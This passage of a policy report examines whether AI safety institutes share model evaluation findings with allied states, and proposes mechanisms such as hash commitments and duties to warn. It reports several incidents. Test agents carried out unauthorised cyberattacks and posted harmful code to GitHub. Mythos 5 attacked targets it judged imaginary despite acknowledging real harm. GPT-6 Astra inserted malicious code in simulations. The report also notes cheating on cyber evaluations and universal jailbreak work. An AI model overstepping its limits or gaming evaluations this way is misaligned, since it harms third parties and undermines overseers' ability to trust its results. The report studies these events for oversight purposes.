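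The Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible about why and how evaluators run a test, with "selective disclosure" of sensitive details. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives jailbreak methods and test questions about weapons or cyberattacks as examples of details to withhold. The danger of publishing such details is not a strong reason to withhold them from a partner state that can store them safely.

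Britain has also made its own agreements. In May 2026, it and Australia made it a goal to share information on emerging AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. When the UK government (2026) announced the agreement, it described AISI as sharing "best practice" with other countries, which is narrower than sharing findings.

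| Document | What it covers | Is sharing findings a duty? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum, April 2024 | Information from all the institutes' activities | No, an aim | National laws, regulations and contracts |
| Seoul statement, May 2024 | Information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks | No, a possible step | "As appropriate" |
| US–UK technology deal, September 2025 | Measurement, understanding of advanced models, staff exchanges | Unmentioned | Not binding; suspended in December 2025 |
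| UK–Australia memorandum, May 2026 | Information on emerging capabilities and risks | No, an aim | None attached to that aim |
| Network's guide, July 2026 | Methods for automated tests | Unmentioned | Excludes safeguard testing and interpretation of results |

### Joint tests

At first the institutes did more than they had promised. Under the 2024 memorandum, they planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested two models before their release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. British officials therefore helped produce findings about American products that nobody outside the companies and the two governments could yet examine.

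AISI's list of its work includes no later joint test of an unreleased American model. The two institutes may have needed joint tests less, since each had its own arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic by 2025.

The wider network has mostly exchanged methods. It presented findings from its first joint test at its launch, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET*. In a later exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim as building better, shared ways to test agents.

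The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 was closer to a warning. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, so other governments had a few days to read them before anyone could run a private copy.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with leading American models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards off. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best American models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, while Kimi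 K3 did so with none.

The American scores suggest that some cooperation on American models continued after the June order, because both institutes put their names to results from models without their usual protections. But the published averages do not show which institute ran each test, so CAISI may have given AISI nothing that AISI could not have measured itself.

### What AISI publishes, including its own mistakes

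Any government can read AISI's published findings without an agreement, and many of those published in 2026 concerned American models. AISI reported on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. In February it described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described AISI's methods for testing whether models follow their developers' intentions and applied them to four leading models, one of them unreleased.

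AISI continued to publish unflattering results after CAISI's reported pause. In July it reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In those attacks the model tried to slip harmful code into software that other people rely on.

AISI does not publish everything, and it does not always publish quickly. It says it shares "many" of its findings. Its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models drew partly on internal tests from 2025. Partner states may have seen those results earlier through private channels.

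The incident report of August 2026 is a test of whether an institute will publish something that damages its reputation. According to AISI, its test agents carried out unauthorised attacks from 25 to 28 July, until an alert about traffic through the anonymity network Tor exposed them. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI admitted several failings. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider it. Some tasks were set up wrongly, which led the agent to treat them as unsolvable within the rules. AISI planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

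Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, where the agents had posted harmful code, and contacted other people affected. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) adds that AISI promptly brought in CAISI, the developers, the NCSC and Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre. If the comment is right, AISI shared an embarrassing finding with its American partner without waiting to be asked.

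AISI would have struggled to keep the whole incident secret, because the agents had left traces on a public website and a volunteer had already spotted and rejected the harmful code. But outsiders could not have known about the faulty tasks or the missing monitoring, so AISI still disclosed more than it had to.

It also kept publishing its investigations. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described replaying the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor grounds, that its targets were imaginary. It also often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, which is useful for a foreign ministry or hospital to know before giving an agent internet access.

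AISI lost some pride and perhaps some goodwill with Anthropic by being open, but the British government did not lose a means of spying, so *V* in the earlier rule was close to zero. The incident is therefore good evidence that AISI will report its own mistakes, but much weaker evidence that Britain would share a finding it wanted to exploit.

### The June 2026 order against foreign users

Withholding a model can matter more to an ally than withholding a report about it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected users. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to keep both from foreign nationals.

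Lutnick used export controls, which can apply inside the United States because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered that wider shutdown.

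Officials feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company had apparently warned the government of a way around the safeguards. The administration had not yet set up the classified tests that Trump had ordered ten days earlier.

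Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the danger justified the order. The government's letter gave no details, and officials had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. Anthropic understood that the jailbreak mainly involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which the company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. But if its account is right, the government acted on a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards before giving Anthropic a written description of it.

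Concern about diversion, in which an approved buyer passes a controlled product on to someone else, may help explain why the ban covered British and Australian officials. Fear of Chinese and Russian spies does not by itself explain their inclusion. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls. Another possible explanation is that a ban on all foreigners is quicker to write than a list of trusted countries.

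AISI had publicly reported a weakness in Fable 5 on the day of its launch. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the staff who attack a model's safeguards), wrote that he and a colleague had developed a jailbreak within hours of getting access. The Stack quoted AISI as having made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". The Brennan Center traces the order to a company's warning, and these accounts don't show that AISI's finding contributed to it. But the sequence suggests that institutes may have an incentive to withhold findings, because reporting a weakness in an American model could give Washington a reason to cut off their own countries.

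Users in allied countries lost access without warning, as the University of Surrey noted. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to leading models as "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The Executive Brief's *Trump orders Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offline* reports that President Macron of France called the order a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but objected to the limits. At a G7 meeting he warned against "non-cooperation between democracies". Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, called security a "shared challenge" that went beyond any one country.

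The order's terms also covered AISI's British staff, since they are foreign nationals. Anthropic's statement does not mention whether these staff lost testing access. If they did, the interruption was short, because by 25 July AISI was running Mythos 5 with some of the model's filters off.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Mayer Brown (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the partners as more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. A British engineer at one of those companies could then use Mythos 5, but a British official in London would still have needed a separate exception from the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5.

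Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access. Americans had also been without the models for most of the 18 days because of how Anthropic complied. Allies were at a clear disadvantage only for the last four days, after the American partners had regained access to Mythos 5. If open models catch up in four to seven months, an Australian waterworks that wanted to search its own systems with Fable 5 lost 9 to 15 per cent of its head start.

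The lasting damage may be to allies' confidence that they will have access to a model when they need it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called American policy volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. Bove reports that Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its leading models for testing before release. In September, Anthropic declined to give AISI Mythos 5.1. These events fit a pattern of Anthropic moving closer to Washington and away from London, but it could have had other reasons for refusing.

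### Which governments saw Mythos early

Britain had early access to several of these models. AISI evaluated Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic lists AISI and the American government among those that attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Access to Mythos was narrow from the start. Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Anthropic and the Trump administration both tried to restrict it until experts realised that other companies, including some in China, had or would soon have models with similar capabilities.

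Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said after the April evaluation that many governments were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she wanted Britain to cooperate on AI security with France, Germany and Canada. Kendall had an interest in presenting AISI as valuable, but her claim is plausible because those governments had to protect their hospitals and power stations against a model they might not be able to examine.

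Her remark does not show whether AISI briefed anyone privately or referred them to its website. The reactions to the June order also do not show whether the European Commission, Japan or India had asked for early access to Mythos, or whether anyone had refused them. European officials objected to losing a product their citizens could already use, not to being denied a preview.

### Why a willing institute might be unable to share

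Suppose CAISI wants to warn Australia about the model in the waterworks example. The model is unreleased, so CAISI must check whether its agreement with the developer allows it to share the results. A developer that has not given Australia the model may not want Australia to have a detailed account of it. The terms of these agreements can also change. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

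If CAISI ran the test in a classified setting, an official would also have to approve the result's release to Australia, and the Australian recipient would need a security clearance to read it. CAISI could more easily send the result to Britain, but under the third-party rule AISI could not pass it to Australia without American consent, even with the UK–Australia memorandum in place.

If AISI had tested the model itself, the finding would be British, and AISI would need the developer's consent to share it but not the US government's. When AISI loses direct access to a model, Australia and Germany therefore lose a possible source of warnings that the United States does not control.

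AISI's links with British intelligence could make some of this sharing easier. It has worked with the NCSC on how to report jailbreaks and on how defenders can use advanced AI. A classified American finding could reach Britain through the NCSC's parent, GCHQ, even if AISI's staff could not receive it.

The same links could also discourage sharing. If a model that AISI was testing found the router flaw, the NCSC would probably want to tell the manufacturer, while other parts of GCHQ might want to use the flaw. AISI's published work with the NCSC is all defensive and shows no sign that GCHQ has kept such a flaw. But another country might hesitate to give AISI a sensitive finding if it thought GCHQ's hackers would read it.

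*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how AISI and CAISI have both moved from "safety" towards "security", and how some independent evaluators have also moved closer to national security bodies. Such ties help an institute get secret information about threats, and may also mean that more of what it learns is secret from the beginning.

### How strong the evidence of withholding is

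None of these agreements, joint tests or press accounts contains a documented case of an AI institute keeping a finding from a partner state, which would be the best evidence of withholding. This is only mildly reassuring, because no agreement described here requires an institute to tell its partner that a result exists, and a partner cannot complain about a result it doesn't know about.

The evidence for the second grade, withholding models, is firm. The American government withheld models from every foreign national in June, and Anthropic withheld them from AISI in September. The June order is the better precedent for how states behave because a government made the decision. It covered Britain and Australia even though they are allies and the rule was aimed at China and Russia. The September refusal was a company's decision, and it is more certain than Kelly's reports that OpenAI would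 also stop supplying AISI.

The claim that governments withhold findings from their partners rests on inference, the third grade. CAISI publishes less about American models, but it could be sending the results to London privately. The 2025 technology deal does not mention findings, but the 2024 memorandum already did. The network may have turned towards methods to keep secrets, or because its ten members have different laws and interests and struggle to agree on anything more sensitive.

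The United States is most likely to withhold findings from the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, because the results are secret from the start and the order gives allies no role. But the NSA helps to run the tests and has very close ties to GCHQ, so Britain could be learning more through GCHQ than through AISI. Japan, South Korea and Kenya belong to the network of AI institutes but not to the Five Eyes, so they cannot count on learning about the results through intelligence agencies.

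## Commitments that could limit withholding

The institutes' current agreements let either side withhold a finding without disclosing that it exists. Governments have accepted stricter disclosure duties for nuclear accidents, epidemics and software flaws, and those duties show which clauses a commitment to share AI findings would need.

### Existing duties to report across borders

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, has the strictest wording. States adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and the OECD NEA counts 136 parties on its page *Early Notification Convention*. A state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" if an accident on its territory may release enough radioactive material to affect safety in another country. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause and the release,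 but may do so in confidence. The text has no exception for national security.

A state can still deny that anything happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in reactors. AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reports that Russia denied an accident, though French experts thought one between the Volga and the Urals was the probable source. An international commission examined the evidence, but ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that no joint conclusion was possible.

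Even if the French were right, Russia may not have broken the convention, because the French also judged the amounts measured in Europe harmless. Other countries knew about the release only because the wind carried it to their instruments. They can't detect an AI finding this way, so a promise to share findings needs some other check.

The International Health Regulations require states to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international emergency within 24 hours. Under the amended text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the 24 hours begin once the state has assessed the event, so a government can delay its duty to report by delaying its assessment. The amendments took effect in September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). They put more pressure on a state that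 refuses WHO's help, because they say WHO "should", rather than "may", tell other countries what it knows if the danger is serious enough.

The closest global rule on software flaws is much weaker. In a 2021 report, United Nations experts explained a norm that states "should encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. An agency that kept the router flaw secret could claim to follow this norm if it encouraged others to report flaws and had no remedy of its own to share.

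The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has firmer rules. It requires a manufacturer to warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in a product it sells in the EU. The team must then pass the report on without delay to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the manufacturers' duty began on 11 September 2026.

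A team that wants to delay sharing must immediately tell ENISA its reasons and when it will share. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) limits those reasons. The team must judge that sharing would do more harm than good and that restrictions on handling the report would not solve the problem. One of four conditions must also hold, such as the manufacturer expecting a fix within 72 hours. If the fix is late, the team must share the report.

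The Act doesn't require a spy agency to report a flaw that it found itself. But the Act's definition of an exploited flaw has no exception for government hackers, so a manufacturer that caught an agency using the router flaw would probably have to report it.

| Duty | What it covers | Deadline | Main exceptions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention | Accidents that may affect safety in another state | "Forthwith" | Accidents without such effects | Disputes can go to the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out |
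| Health regulations | Events that may be an international emergency | 24 hours after assessment | Lesser events, though states should still keep WHO informed | WHO should share what it knows if a state refuses help and the danger is serious |
| UN norm | Encouraging reports of flaws and sharing remedies | None | None needed, since the norm is voluntary | States may survey their own efforts |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | 24 hours for the first warning | Essential national security interests; justified delays in passing reports on | Binding, but too new to have much of a record |

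### A default of sharing and a duty to warn

The EU's rule for response teams could be adapted to AI findings. For example, the United States, Britain and Australia could agree that whichever government tested a model would send the finding to the other two within 14 days of the test ending. A government that wanted to withhold the finding would instead have to send a notice giving the reason, such as a developer's contract or an intelligence operation, and the date when officials would reconsider.

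The notice would be valuable even if the finding itself were never shared. Australia could ask the developer about the model, run its own test or raise the matter through its intelligence agencies. Britain and the United States accepted a similar rule for interception methods in the UKUSA agreement of 1946. A deadline would also force officials to decide, which Executive Order 14409 does not do.

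An official could evade the promise by writing "national security" on every notice. The three governments could make this harder by agreeing on a list of specific reasons and the evidence each one requires, as the Commission has done. An official could also keep calling a result preliminary, so the time limit should start when the test ends, not when somebody approves the report.

The simplest way to evade a commitment would be to have a different agency run the test. A promise that applied only to CAISI would not cover the classified hacking tests that the NSA helps run, so the promise would have to bind the whole government.

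A narrower commitment would require a government to warn a partner state within 24 hours if a test revealed a credible risk of death, injury or the loss of an essential service there. Governments might accept this with fewer exceptions because it would cover only serious dangers.

But the wording of the threshold could make the duty useless. A duty limited to impending threats, like the American intelligence agencies' duty to warn, would not require a warning about a model that could break into waterworks until somebody planned to use it. If the duty instead covered anything that "may" cause harm, as the nuclear convention does, every strong new model might require a warning, and recipients would start to ignore the warnings.

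The health regulations reduce this problem by giving every state the same written instrument for deciding which events to report. An AI version could require officials to state whether the model completed a simulated attack without help, whether the partner's essential services use the affected equipment, and whether they could do anything to protect themselves. An official could still answer dishonestly, but would have to do so in writing.

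### Tiered sharing, joint tests and expiry dates

A partner state often needs to know what a model can do but not how the testers found out. Under tiered sharing, an institute would send every partner the capability level and any protective measures, but give the method only to the developer and others who need it to fix the problem. Similarly, the EU's rules let a response team send part of a report if that is enough for the recipients to protect themselves, but require it to send the rest once a fix is available.

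An institute could technically keep this promise with a statement too vague to be useful, such as "the model has notable cyber skills". A standard form could require the score, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, and a comparison with models the partner already knows. The partner would still have to trust the score, because it could not repeat the test without the questions and the model.

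Joint testing removes that problem because both governments have the result from the start. But a government could test a model alone first and invite its partner only if the result was harmless. It could also reserve joint tests for foreign models, where it has little to hide. The partners could prevent this by drawing lots, before any testing begins, to decide which models to test jointly. If they chose a third of all models this way, a government that hoped to hide its results on six models would have only a 9 per cent chance, or (2/3)^6, of keeping its partner out of all six tests. The developers would have to agree to the draw in advance.

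An expiry date ends secrecy automatically unless somebody renews it, so the official who wants to keep a finding secret has to persuade colleagues, rather than the one who wants to share it. The date must be early. A yearly review, like the VEP's for retained flaws, would be too slow, because open models have recently caught up with closed ones in four to seven months. If secrecy about a capability level ended 30 days after the model's release, partners would still have at least three months to prepare.

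Anthropic's policy for software flaws uses such a deadline to keep a software maker from blocking publication by staying silent. If the maker does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline passes. A maker that is making progress on a repair can get 14 more days. But Anthropic also reserves the right to change deadlines in "extenuating circumstances".

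A government could evade an expiry date by repeatedly extending it. Requiring a more senior official to approve each extension would make that harder. Some details should stay secret much longer, such as a jailbreak that makes an open-weight model explain how to build a weapon, because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Hash commitments

Hashes let outsiders later check when a government knew something, without revealing it to them at the time. Suppose CAISI finds on 3 March that a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack.

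1. CAISI writes a record of the finding and adds a long random number.
2. It puts the record through a public formula called a hash function. One such function, SHA-3-512, turns any text into a string of 128 characters. The same text always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one.
3. On 4 March CAISI publishes the string, and its partners save dated copies.
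4. On 1 September CAISI releases the record and the random number.
5. Anyone can put them through the same function. If the result matches the saved string, CAISI had that exact text by 4 March.

No known practical method can recover the record from the string or find a different record that produces the same string. The random number protects short findings. Without it, if the record contained only the number of steps the model completed, an outsider could hash all 33 possible answers, from 0 to 32, and see which one matched.

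Anthropic began doing this for software flaws in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of reports and exploits and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents until somebody reveals the file, and that the files "could be empty".

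According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each record of a flaw includes its location, technical details and severity, plus a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic now uses a fixed format so that everyone who checks a record gets the same hash. The public initially sees only the record's hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the product's maker about the flaw, it publishes the severity. When the disclosure period ends, it names the product and normally releases the record for checking.

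Anthropic never removes a hash from the list, even if it withdraws the finding. If hashes could be removed, an institute could register two contradictory conclusions, reveal the more convenient one and delete the other's hash. If both hashes stay on the list, partners can ask about the conclusion it didn't reveal.

Outsiders have already used the list to check whether Anthropic reveals flaws on time. In June 2026, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed. Garrity also noticed that the list omitted a flaw Anthropic had publicly identified in April. That flaw was on Anthropic's dashboard by November.

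The dates on the list are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it calculated or first published the hash. An outsider can therefore be sure only that a hash existed by the time somebody else saved a copy. Governments that used hashes would need to send them to one another promptly or deposit them with an independent body.

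An agency can publish a hash to prove later that it knew something at the time. If GCHQ had published one when it discovered BlueKeep, it could later have proved how early it knew about the flaw, which would have helped answer Weaver's question about why it told Microsoft. But the NSA could not have used a hash to prove that it didn't know about Heartbleed, because an agency can know about a flaw without publishing a hash.

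That is also the main limit for partner states, because CAISI could leave any finding it wanted to hide unregistered. Anthropic's list is also an incomplete record of what its models have found, because it covers only flaws the company has reported or plans to report.

### An outside reviewer

A reviewer with a security clearance could look for findings that an institute never registered. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner already inspects GCHQ's decisions about software flaws. A reviewer of AI evaluations would also have evidence from developers, who know which models they supplied and when. If a developer had supplied eight models but the institute had sent its partners reports or notices about only six, the reviewer could ask about the other two.

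This check would not work for open-weight models, which an institute can download without telling anyone. To discover those tests, the reviewer would need a legal right to see the institute's computing records. A government could still hide a finding by assigning the test to an agency outside the reviewer's remit.

A national reviewer would also tend to check whether officials had followed national rules rather than whether Australia was safe. Partner states could ask each country's reviewer to certify how many findings that country had withheld from them and why. A jointly appointed reviewer would be more convincing, but the United States would have to show its secrets to someone other states had helped choose.

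### The waterworks under two designs

In the hypothetical waterworks case, CAISI has found three flaws in the controller and learned that an unreleased American model can probably find more. Suppose the test ends on day 0, and on day 60 the developer releases the model and describes its hacking skills. Australia needs 150 days to disconnect its controllers from the internet.

The table compares a duty to warn within 24 hours with a default of sharing within 14 days. It assumes the duty covers known flaws in essential services but not a general ability to find flaws.

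| What CAISI knows | Duty to warn | Default of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Three flaws that no agency wants to use | Australia learns of them by day 1 | Australia learns of them by day 14 |
| Three flaws that the NSA wants to use | Australia learns of them by day 1, unless the duty exempts intelligence operations | Australia learns by day 14 that the United States is withholding something |
| The model's ability to find more flaws | Australia learns of it on day 60 | Australia learns of it by day 14 |

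If no agency wants to use the three flaws, the choice of design hardly matters, because CAISI would tell the controller's maker anyway.

The outcome is different for the model's ability. Suppose an equally capable open model appears four months after the release, on day 180. Under the default, Australia starts disconnecting controllers on day 14 and finishes on day 164, with 16 days to spare. Under the duty to warn, it starts on day 60 and finishes on day 210, so some plants are exposed for 30 days. During that time, a criminal who ran the open model once would have a 94 per cent chance of finding a flaw, as calculated earlier. If the open model took seven months to appear, Australia would finish in time under either design.

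The duty to warn works better than the default if an adversary uses the same controller and the NSA wants to exploit the flaws. A duty without an intelligence exception would force the United States to warn Australia, whereas the default would produce only a notice. But the United States would be least likely to accept that version, since Australia might tell the maker and end the operation.

Neither design would work as described if CAISI's agreement with the developer barred CAISI from sharing results on an unreleased model. The governments would have to change such agreements first.

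### Objections and replies

Each additional recipient of a finding makes a leak more likely. If ten governments each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 18 per cent. In October 2017, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated countries' ruthenium readings on an internal system, and somebody later leaked them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

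A leaked finding that a model is good at hacking is useful to criminals, but far less useful than a working exploit. Under tiered sharing, most partners do not receive the exploit.

The EU's rules also let a response team delay sending a report to a counterpart that cannot keep it secure, until that counterpart shows it has fixed the problem. This is better than permanently excluding weaker partners, but it could still be unfair. The European Commission gives a serious lack of resources as an example of such a security problem, so poorer countries might regularly hear last.

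Developers might respond to a sharing rule by refusing to let institutes test their models. A company could reasonably worry about confidential results reaching a dozen governments, some of which support its competitors. The European Union can require reports because manufacturers want to sell in its market, and its Act provides that reporting a flaw does not in itself increase their liability. AISI depends on voluntary access, which Anthropic had already refused for one model even without a sharing rule.

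Institutes could offer similar reassurance and specify in their testing agreements which results would go to which governments. There are signs that developers would accept some sharing. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the terms of Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos to find flaws, so that participants could share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had also proposed that developers tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic coordinated with NIST and industry before publishing an attack on the cryptographic algorithm HAWK in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

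These examples involve one company and mostly concern software flaws, so they are limited evidence about capability results. Developers are most likely to refuse if Britain acts alone, because a developer could stop working with AISI and continue with CAISI. If both governments required the same terms, a developer could not avoid them by switching institutes.

An institute might also avoid tests whose results it would have to share. The Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers a similar incentive not to look for attacks, since the 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when they become aware of one. The Act partly counters this by also requiring manufacturers to have a process for handling flaws. Partner states could likewise discourage institutes from avoiding tests by agreeing on a minimum set for every leading model.

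A government would harm itself by not testing at all. If the United States stopped checking whether models could attack waterworks, its own waterworks would get no warning. It would be more likely to move the tests to a secret agency than to stop them, so the minimum set would have to apply wherever the testing took place.

Finally, many states may not want a binding agreement. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) describes years of UN talks in which states disagreed about whether to implement the existing voluntary norms on cybersecurity or write new rules. In 2023, most of the states that spoke, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, considered the existing norms sufficient. Some participants later proposed norms on AI, but no new norm won enough support to enter the final report in 2025.

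A few close allies could make a smaller agreement without waiting for the UN. They could begin by exchanging hashes and notices of withholding, which would disclose that a finding existed but not what it was. A burst of hashes soon after an institute received a new model would still suggest that the model was unusually capable. The institutes could reduce this risk by sending hashes only to one another, in monthly batches.
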